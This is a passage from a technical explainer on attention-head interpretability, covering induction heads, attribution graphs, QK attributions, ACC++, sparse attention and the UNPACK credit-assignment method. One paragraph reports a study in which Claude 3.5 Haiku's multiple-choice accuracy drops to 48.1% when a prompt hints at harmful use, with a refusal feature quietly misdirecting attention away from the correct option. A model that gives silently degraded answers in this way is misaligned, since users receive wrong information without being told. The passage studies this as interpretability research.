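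To check that these parts mattered, they removed the highest-scoring part from one S-inhibition head at a time. This generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the right name over the wrong one by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for head 7.3. They found one or two dominant directions for Q- and V-composition, but not for K-composition.

A few large weights can dominate the composition score. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) therefore compare only the sets of directions that two heads write and read, ignoring the size of the weights. If the heads share three directions exactly and the rest are at right angles, the projection kernel is 3. They ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small and checked how well the top pairs picked out the 36 heads with known roles. On a scale where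 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265.

Weights can show that two heads are able to communicate, but not that they did on a particular prompt. They can also include connections that don't help the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The model has to fit many connections into a small residual stream, and some of them are side effects of others. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output increased the model's loss by only 0.01.

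### How an induction head works

The K-composition in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model produces *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit.

Predicting that B will follow A because it did earlier in the text takes two heads. A *previous-token head* at B attends to A and records in B's residual stream that the previous token was A. When A appears again, the query of an *induction head* in a later layer matches this record in B's key, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B to the output. A one-layer model can't do this because the key at B would contain information only about B itself.

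Elhage and colleagues confirmed that their induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually go together don't help. When an induction head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token and adds almost nothing, as with the no-op sinks described earlier.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates the mechanism in terms of *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to stand for one recognisable thing and are found by training a sparse dictionary. The note is informal and mostly describes what its author expects, not new measurements. A previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), meaning "the previous token was X". The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one. Its OV circuit then turns a feature Y at that earlier position into say(Y), which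 makes the model produce Y.

This also explains why Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive eigenvalues in 2021 when they multiplied the previous-token head's OV matrix by the induction head's QK matrix. If each X matches its own prev(X) and little else, the large entries of the combined matrix are positive and lie on its diagonal, so we should expect positive eigenvalues.

The two-head account is simpler than what some models do. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests it in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. It feeds the induction heads information from an unrelated text wherever the account says their input doesn't matter. If the account were complete, the model would still predict just as well. Replacing the induction heads' entire input raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the table shows how much of this increase the model avoided when it kept only the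 information the account specifies.

| Information kept from the real text | Share of the difference avoided |
|---|---|
| Values use only the token's own embedding | 90% |
| Keys use only the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries use only the current token's embedding | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

A broader account avoided 86% of the difference. It allows keys and queries to depend on the last three tokens, and it includes first-layer heads that attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it. So tokens other than the first A can also help determine where an induction head attends.

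Induction heads also matter in larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova removed a small number of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of random guessing. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a token is repeated, several open models give the highest probability to the token that followed it the first time.

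### A deciding token that gets no credit

Suppose a model has read A B C A and should predict B. Thanks to the previous-token head, the induction head's attention score at B is 5, while the other three positions have scores of 1. The weight on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+3e^1}=0.95.$$

Suppose also that the position holding B adds 6 to the logit for B per unit of attention weight, and that the other positions add nothing to it. If we replace the first A with D, the record at B no longer matches the query, so the score at B falls to 1 and the head attends equally to all four positions.

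| Position | Weight in A B C A | Added to the logit of B | Weight in D B C A | Added to the logit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 5.69 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Last A | 0.02 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 5.69 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Replacing the first A removes 4.19 logits, most of the head's contribution. But if we freeze the attention weights at their values for A B C A, the same replacement changes nothing. B still has a weight of 0.95 and adds 5.69 logits, so an attribution with frozen attention assigns all the credit to B and none to the first A.

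The shares sum exactly to 5.69, and B supplied the whole vector. An attribution that follows only values can therefore sum exactly and still omit a token that decided the answer. Checking conservation can't reveal the omission, because the missing token affected the size of B's share without supplying any part of it.

The last A gets no credit either, although replacing it would break the match and remove 4.19 logits. Replacing B would remove the full 5.69. The effects of replacing each of the three tokens add up to 14.07, far more than the head's contribution, because the prediction depends on having all three at once. To include the first and last A in an attribution, we need a rule for following keys and queries as well as values.

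The first A could get some credit if the induction head's values also used what the previous-token head wrote at B, which would be V-composition. That credit would measure the written vector's direct effect on the logit, but not how the first A led the induction head to attend to B.

Using an ordinary gradient instead of freezing the weights solves only part of the problem. The gradient of the logit with respect to the score at B is $6\times0.95\times0.05$, or about 0.30 using unrounded weights. Multiplying by the increase of 4 in the score gives an estimate of 1.19 logits, compared with the true 4.19. If the score at B were 9, the estimate would be 0.05 and the true effect 4.49. The estimates are too small because the softmax is saturated, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this may hide the token that made an induction head attend where it did.

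*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates a head's effect on later attention patterns from its effect on later values by removing each first-layer head of a two-layer model in two ways. When the removal could change only the patterns, one previous-token head was important for many second-layer heads. When the patterns were frozen and the removal could change only the values, removing that head made the model slightly more accurate, as did removing two other heads that help form the patterns. Freezing attention can therefore make a head that the model relies on to find the answer look useless or even harmful.

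The same gap appears in a large commercial model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". An earlier attribution with frozen attention had found a strong direct connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows where the model got the name but not why it attended there.

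Part of the reason is that some heads record the first "Aunt" at "Sally", much as a previous-token head would. Kamath and colleagues then reduced the features at "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle, but only in the QK circuits of selected heads. They did not directly change the values that these heads could copy from "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

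## Why did a head attend where it did?

To find out why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally", Kamath and colleagues broke the attention scores down into contributions from features. Their method extends *attribution graphs*, which trace a prediction through features instead of whole heads and MLPs.

### What an attribution graph contains

Ameisen and colleagues build these graphs with a *transcoder*, a wide substitute for an MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at any token. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

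$$z^l=\text{JumpReLU}(x^lW_{\text{enc}}^l),\qquad \hat m^l=\sum_{k\le l}z^kW_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}.$$

Here $z^l$ holds the feature activations at layer $l$, and $\hat m^l$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

When features replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the output the features predict. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and the resulting model reproduces the original run exactly.

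The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the candidate logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A source with an activation of 4 and a $w$ of 0.5 adds 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so they satisfy conservation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, but pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses only 20% of the behaviour explained.

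Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, provide an open-source version that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Later work has focused on improving the nodes. One measure of their quality is the *replacement score*, the fraction of the influence from the embeddings to the logit that avoids error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that letting the number of active features vary between layers raised this score by 0.04. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are effectively neurons, and finds that substitutes built from neurons keep the model's output closer to the original.

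However, better nodes don't explain attention. A graph could have a perfect replacement score without explaining any head's attention pattern, because the score measures only what passes through the frozen heads.

Sometimes this matters little. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and found a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where heads attend. On many other prompts, they found the graphs "essentially useless". When asked which of three years World War II ended in, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses option B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the prompt, but doesn't show why the model chose that letter over "A" or "C". In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say their biggest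 remaining question is why models attend where they do.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is *bilinear*, meaning that it is linear in the query position's vector when we hold the key position's vector fixed, and the other way round. If we can write both vectors as sums, we can therefore multiply out the score. Kamath and colleagues get these sums from *sparse autoencoders*, dictionaries trained to rebuild a vector from a few active features. They train one on the residual stream at each layer. With the normalisation scale frozen, the vector at position $i$ is

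$$\hat x_i=\sum_f z_{if}\,d_f+b+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $z_{if}$ is the activation of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the dictionary failed to rebuild. Using $M=W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ as before, we get

$$s_{ij}=\hat x_iM\hat x_j^\top=\sum_{f,g}z_{if}\,z_{jg}\,\big(d_fMd_g^\top\big)+\text{terms containing }b\text{ or }\varepsilon.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. This decomposition is called a *QK attribution*, and its terms add up exactly to the attention score.

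Suppose the last position of a multiple-choice prompt has two active features, "must pick an option" (activation 2) and "end of prompt" (activation 1). The position containing the right answer, "1945", has the features "correct answer" (activation 3) and "a year" (activation 1). The last number in each product is an invented value for $d_fMd_g^\top$.

| Query feature | With "correct answer" | With "a year" |
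|---|---|---|
| "Must pick an option" | 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "End of prompt" | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 |

The four terms add up to 5.0. If the bias and error terms add another 0.5, the score is 5.5, and 4.8 of it comes from one pair. Removing either feature of that pair would remove the whole 4.8.

Real lists are much longer. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, query and key. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest. Several unrelated pairs often contribute to the same score. When Haiku predicts "Sue" after "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The query's bias also interacts with general name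 features, which suggests that these heads generally attend to names whatever the current token is.

### Which head carried the edge?

A QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so we first need to know which heads matter. These are hard to identify in a transcoder graph, because a single edge can span many layers and combine every route through the heads in between. As in the path expansion, the number of routes multiplies with each layer.

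Putting features at every layer cuts these routes short. Each edge then covers only one layer, so it can pass through several heads side by side but never through a chain of them. An edge between adjacent layers has three parts, which go through the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream. If the source feature $s$ is at position $j$ and the target $t$ is at position $i$, head $h$ contributes

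$$z_s\,z_t\,a_{ij}^h\,\big(d_sW_V^hW_O^h\big)\cdot d_t.$$

Kamath and colleagues call this the *head loading*. It depends on both the attention weight and what the head does to the source feature. Suppose the source feature has an activation of 2 and the target feature has an activation of 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.6 that turns one unit of the source into 0.5 units along the target's direction has a loading of 0.6. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 that produces only 0.05 units has a loading of 0.09, so the head that attends more strongly contributes less to the edge.

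Kamath and colleagues considered two other ways to keep edges short: using features to replace each attention layer's output, or using them to describe it. Both accumulated larger errors across layers, until error nodes dominated the attributions. Features of the residual stream avoid this problem, but the graph then has no transcoder to make the step through an MLP linear. They use a gradient for that step instead, so an edge that passes through an MLP may hold only for that prompt.

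### How Haiku picks an option

For the question about World War II, the edges from option B to the answer go through fairly few heads. In these heads, "correct answer" features in the key interact with query features that mark the need for a multiple-choice answer. The query's bias also interacts with the "correct answer" features, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.

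To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" features at option B, either alone or while adding them to option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer validated the mechanism. They could not explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features. The graph points to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

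A later note by Anthropic shows why negative terms matter too. Its researchers gave Haiku 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended to that option reliably.

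The QK attributions pointed to a query feature for refusing a request and redirecting the user. It interacted negatively with key features for harmful phrases, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs, but had almost no interaction with "correct answer". Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. The second test did not change the features available to the heads' values, so it is good evidence that the refusal feature affects accuracy through attention scores. The evidence on the key side is less clear, because reducing a harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the answer, although adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The note presents these results as preliminary.

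"Correct answer" features can't be the whole explanation of multiple choice, because a decoder-only model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests Llama 3 models with the question placed after the options. On one set of science questions, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 91.8%. Nearly the same heads contributed directly to the answer in both orders. This is evidence for a shared mechanism, but the heads could be responding to different features in each order, and a list of direct contributions would not reveal that.

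### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first retrieves the banana's color and then compares it with the one in the question.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and from "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both received strong inputs from the token "banana", mostly from general noun features, and the differences between those inputs did not explain the answers. The heads that carried them clearly differed, with *concordance heads* carrying the edge for yellow and *discordance heads* carrying it for red.

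The QK attributions show why one kind of head attends to "banana" more than the other. A yellow feature in the query and a banana feature in the key raise the concordance heads' score and lower the discordance heads' score. A red feature in the query has the opposite effect. The two kinds of head receive similar inputs from "banana" but produce different outputs. A graph with frozen attention would include both outputs but not the match or mismatch that selected them.

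In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues reduced one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in only the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads, perhaps because a "Yes" requires several kinds of agreement.

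The same heads also respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers five apart interacts with the feature for "5", and the concordance heads attend to the "5". If the prompt has "6" in place of "5", the discordance heads attend to the "6". Here too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum first.

### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

Sometimes the token a head attends to doesn't show why the head attended there. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for studying attention heads, describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that mostly attends between places and people. In one text, however, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

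The largest pair in the QK attribution was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at "a", so the key feature came from that head's output (K-composition) and not from the word "a" itself.

The head seems to attend to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. A country's query vector had an average cosine of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's query and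 key matrices reverse the sign.

If a mismatch drew the head to "a", replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should stop it. With that replacement, the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the median for the 51 other African countries was 0.27. That median is well above the weight for Zambia but far below the weight for Ivory Coast, so the mismatch explains only part of the original attention. Luger and colleagues also found texts where this head did not fit the pattern.

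### Heads with several jobs

An explanation that works on one prompt may miss most of what a head does. Luger and colleagues studied an early head that previous work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". QK attributions for years paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. When the researchers tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the pairing suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999.

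One job may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that each move between positions through a weighted combination of a layer's attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that the natural units of attention often involve more than one head. If so, explaining each head's score separately could mislead.

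Some researchers therefore replace the heads as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B in which *low-rank sparse attention* features replace the attention layers. For each of these features, the site lists the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends. Luger and colleagues point out that such replacements still have complicated QK circuits and can split a single behaviour, such as copying, into many features.

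### From the score to the weight

A QK attribution divides a score into terms, but a head uses the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at all other positions. In the World War II example, suppose the wrong options also have the "a year" feature and the same bias and error terms. Their scores are then 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4, and if we consider only the three options, 1945 has a weight of 0.99. If the score of 1865 then rises to 7, the weight of 1945 falls to 0.18, even though every term in the score of 1945 is unchanged.

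We can at least compare two positions exactly, because the log of the ratio between their weights equals the difference between their scores, as with logits and probabilities. The 0.4 that all three options share therefore has no effect on the choice between them. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a score into parts by a different method and also measures how much of the score remains unexplained, but it too analyzes scores before the softmax.

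Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, uses singular value decomposition to split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, with no need for a trained dictionary. One direction in each pair is read from the query position and the other from the key position. Each earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate *signal*. The candidates on either side add up to the attention score.

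ACC++ then ranks the candidate signals by applying integrated gradients to the attention weight, with all the competing positions included. It removes the highest-ranked signal, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight falls below a threshold. Removing a key-side signal changes the keys at every available position, because the weight also depends on the competing positions.

In the example with scores of 5.5, 0.4 and 0.4, suppose two earlier heads each wrote one of the query features as a single signal. Removing "must pick an option" lowers the weight on 1945 from 0.99 to 0.40, while removing "end of prompt" lowers it only to 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ would keep only the "must pick an option" signal.

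To trace a whole prediction, the method starts from the components that directly affect the logit and repeats the search for each head it finds. On the task with two names in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ produced graphs with 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with an average of 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for an earlier version that did not use the softmax.

It also found that GPT-2 Small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and name mover 9.9 responds to this mark. When the right name comes first, the same head relies on more general signs of repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions based on texts where each signal was strong. By a statistical test against random texts, 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small had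 a usable description, but only 31% did in Gemma-2 2B. Even a good description doesn't fully explain why a head attended where it did, because ACC++ doesn't trace what made an MLP write a signal.

Many current models use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the same two features can interact differently at different distances. We then need a matrix for each distance instead of the fixed matrix $M$, and the score depends on information that is not in the residual stream. Franco and colleagues apply the rotations to the residual stream vectors instead, so that one matrix per head is enough. This gives the correct score but doesn't show how much of it is due to distance. Kamath and colleagues leave the effect of position to future work. In a text that mentions several aunts, for example, features alone might not explain why a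 head attends to the most recent one.

### Training a model to attend less

We could also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate $g_{ij}$, either 0 or 1, to every attention weight:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Each attention term has a gate, and the query and key determine the probability that it is open. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. A closed gate removes its term completely, and the remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head doesn't need an attention sink when it reads nothing.

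GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections between positions, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. When the sparser GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original model.

Attribution graphs also became easier to explain. Accounting for 90% of an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original model. In the graph for completing "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original model. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the five heads' keys, and features for quoted or bracketed text shaped their queries. Computing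 the head contributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours because closed gates contribute exactly zero.

These explanations apply to the retrained model, which may choose its answers differently from the original even if it predicts text almost as well. Draye and colleagues also tested feature graphs only on GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B would have cost too much. They used a version of GPT-2 that they had retrained on sequences of 64 tokens.

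## Can value, key and query paths be combined in one attribution?

Tracing values divides a logit among the tokens whose content the heads moved, while a QK attribution divides an attention score. We can't add the two directly, because raising a score by 1 may change the logit a lot or hardly at all. To credit a token that only helped direct a head's attention, we have to assign part of the head's contribution to the logit to its keys and queries. Chen and colleagues do this with UNPACK, which follows the value, key and query paths backwards from a single run of the model.

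### Treating heads and MLPs as lookups

UNPACK assumes that heads and MLPs both work as lookups, which select some entries and add up their values. A head's entries are the source positions, and its attention weights determine how strongly it selects each one. An MLP's entries are its neurons, selected by their activations. UNPACK also assumes that the components that helped select an entry deserve credit in proportion to what they added to its selection score. The attention score splits exactly into these contributions if we hold either the query or the key fixed.

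The starting credit comes from direct logit attribution. Each component gets its contribution to the centred logit or to a logit difference, with the final normalisation scale frozen. A component with credit $I$ then divides it among its entries:

$$I_i=I\,\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k},\qquad r_i=\phi_i\,(u_i\cdot d).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attention weight or neuron activation, $u_i$ is the entry's value, and $d$ is initially the direction that raises the logit. For an attention head, this decomposition is the usual split by source position.

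Next, each entry passes its credit to earlier components. A neuron divides its credit in proportion to what each component added to its input. A head sends one third of its credit down each of three branches.

| Branch | Components that receive credit | Credit is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Those that wrote at the source position | Their terms in the attention score, with the query fixed |
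| Query | Those that wrote at the position where the head writes | Their terms in the attention score, with the key fixed |
| Value | Those that wrote at the source position | What they add to the value output along $d$ |

The same rules divide the credit of these components until it reaches the embeddings. We can then add up the credit at each position to get token scores, or keep the routes separate to get labelled paths, such as one from the second "John" through the first MLP to the values of an S-inhibition head.

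### One head worked by hand

The invented induction head from earlier reads A B C A and adds 5.69 to the logit of B. All of this comes from the position holding B, so that position gets all the credit, divided equally among the value, key and query branches at 1.90 each.

The value branch's 1.90 goes to B's embedding, and the query branch's 1.90 goes to the last A. Suppose the attention score of 5 at B consists of 4 from the previous-token head and 1 from B's embedding. The key branch's 1.90 then splits in proportion, with 1.52 going to the previous-token head and 0.38 to B's embedding.

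The previous-token head also splits its 1.52 equally among its key, value and query branches. If it attends only to the first A, the key and value branches each give that token 0.51, and the query branch gives 0.51 to B, where the head wrote. In total, the first A gets 1.01, B gets 2.78 and the last A gets 1.90. The credit still adds up to 5.69, and the first A now has 18% of it, compared with none when we froze attention.

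But the 0.38 for B's embedding is hard to defend. The other positions also had scores of 1, so this term did not affect where the head attended. As with AttnLRP, adding the same amount to every score would change the credits but not the attention weights. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure how strongly two components interact, because they look at how a component's terms vary between positions, but their rule for dividing credit uses the raw scores.

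A similar difficulty arises further back, at the previous-token head. This head matters here because its output matches the induction head's query, but UNPACK's detailed rules still use the direction $d$ from the induction head's output for the key branch. If the previous-token head had attended to several positions, UNPACK might have credited the wrong one.

### When the terms nearly cancel

Suppose instead that the score of 5 consists of +15 from the previous-token head and −10 from another head. Dividing the key branch's 1.90 by the ordinary rule gives +5.69 and −3.79. Over many layers, such steps can produce enormous credits of both signs. UNPACK therefore replaces the denominator with

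$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\,\max\Big(\Big|\sum_k r_k\Big|,\;0.8\sum_k|r_k|\Big).$$

The magnitudes in the example add up to 25, so the denominator becomes 20 instead of 5. The two heads now get +1.42 and −0.95, and three-quarters of the branch's credit disappears.

This floor applies whenever the terms that oppose the total make up over a tenth of the combined magnitude, so it affects more than extreme cases. The neuron with inputs of +3 and −2, for example, would pass on only a quarter of its credit.

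Chen and colleagues tested other floors on ten prompts from the task with two names. With no floor, which conserves credit exactly, "Mary" received more credit than the first "John" on only 70% of the prompts and more than the second "John" on 50%. With a floor of 0.2 or higher, it received more than either "John" on every prompt. The choice of 0.8 therefore has little effect on the ranking, but it does affect the amounts. The average share of positive credit that went to "Mary" rose from 22% with a floor of 0.2 to 42% with a floor of 2.

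### Testing the scores and routes

To test their interaction scores, Chen and colleagues subtracted a component's output from the inputs of later attention layers only, or of later MLPs only. They then measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they ranked components from the same layer by score and by how much worse the predictions became. The average rank correlation was between 0.72 and 0.86 for attention and between 0.86 and 0.96 for MLPs.

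These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose five components per layer with widely spaced scores, which are easier to rank than similar ones. The experiment also tests only the interaction scores, not the three branches or how UNPACK divides credit for a particular prediction.

In a second check, Chen and colleagues started from individual heads in GPT-2 Small instead of the logit. For each head, they looked for the connections that Wang and colleagues had found in the two-name task.

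| Starting head | Branch | Expected earlier heads | Found in the top 100 | Median rank of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Query | S-inhibition | 100% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate token | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction | Key | Previous token | 98% | 3 |

The top 100 is a generous cutoff, so the median ranks are better evidence. The branch labels are also informative, at least for the name movers, whose queries included S-inhibition heads every time but whose keys included them only 48% of the time. The labels separate the branches much less clearly for the S-inhibition heads. Duplicate token heads appeared in the S-inhibition heads' keys 91% of the time, although Wang and colleagues had described a connection through values. This could be a real second connection or a product of UNPACK's rules, and distinguishing between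 them would require an intervention.

The rankings also leave out all heads in the first layer. Chen and colleagues warn that early heads and MLPs get large totals because so many paths pass through them, whether or not they matter to the task. Looking at one branch at a time reveals the expected heads, but in an unfamiliar task we wouldn't know which branch to look at.

Using all three branches gave better token scores than using keys alone. With the best-performing method of dividing credit among positions, "Mary" outranked the first "John" on 99% of prompts, compared with 78% for keys alone. The comparison didn't include a version that follows only values, so it doesn't show how much keys and queries add to ordinary value tracing.

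The scores also differ between two copies of the same name. When Chen and colleagues attributed the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", the first "John" received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%. In control sentences with three different names, the final name received 24% of the credit for its own logit. The second "John" therefore seems to lose credit because the circuit uses it to detect the repetition, rather than because of its position.

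### Why a product has no unique split

The one-third weights are a choice, and no calculation on a single run could have produced the correct ones. Suppose a head has attention weight $a$ and the position adds $v$ to the logit per unit of weight. If another run has $a_0$ and $v_0$, then

$$av-a_0v_0=(a-a_0)v_0+a_0(v-v_0)+(a-a_0)(v-v_0).$$

The first term on the right comes from changing only the weight, and the second from changing only the value. The third is nonzero only when both change. We could give it to the weight, give it to the value or divide it between them, and the credits would add up to the total change in every case.

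A Shapley split gives half of the third term to each factor:

$$\text{credit}_a=(a-a_0)\frac{v+v_0}{2},\qquad\text{credit}_v=(v-v_0)\frac{a+a_0}{2}.$$

The result still depends on the comparison run. In the induction example, $a$ is 0.95 and $v$ is 6. Let X be a token that adds nothing to the logit of B.

| Comparison prompt | Weight | Value | Change in logit | Credit to weight | Credit to value |
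|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D B C A | 0.25 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| A X C A | 0.95 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 |
| D X C A | 0.25 | 0 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make this objection in general. Researchers often justify Shapley values by citing a proof that no other method has a certain set of desirable properties. But an input's absence can be defined in several ways, which give very different answers. A longer list of properties does lead to a single split once we choose a baseline, but those properties don't determine which baseline to choose.

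Grouping also matters, as You et al. showed for AttnLRP. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that Shapley splits have the same problem if we apply them to one multiplication at a time.

We can give the query, key and value a third of the credit each, as in UNPACK. Alternatively, we can split the credit equally between the attention weight and the value, then split the weight's half equally between the query and key, so the query and key get a quarter each and the value gets half.

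### Measuring the three shares

With a comparison prompt, we can measure the shares instead of choosing them. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, run each head with all eight combinations of queries, keys and values from an original and a comparison prompt. If $S_C$ is the head's score when only the parts in $C$ come from the original prompt, the query's Shapley value is

$$\tfrac13(S_Q-S_\varnothing)+\tfrac16(S_{QK}-S_K)+\tfrac16(S_{QV}-S_V)+\tfrac13(S_{QKV}-S_{KV}).$$

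We can apply this to the induction head, with D X C E as the comparison prompt. The attention weight on the second position rises from $a_0 = 0.25$ to $a = 0.95$ only if the query and key both come from the original prompt. The query and key each get $v(a-a_0)/3 = 1.40$, about a quarter of the total, and the value gets $v(a+2a_0)/3 = 2.90$, about half.

In a longer prompt, a head without a match would spread its attention over more positions, so $a_0$ would be smaller. As $a_0$ approaches zero, all three shares approach one third. UNPACK's equal weights therefore suit a very selective head in a long prompt, if the comparison changes the query, key and value together.

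Saurez and colleagues found that, at the last position in GPT-2 Small, queries accounted for most of the name movers' scores and keys for most of the S-inhibition heads' scores. Using the same weights for every head would hide this difference. But these shares would change with a different comparison prompt, and the method leaves out the effects of normalisation and of what heads write at earlier positions.

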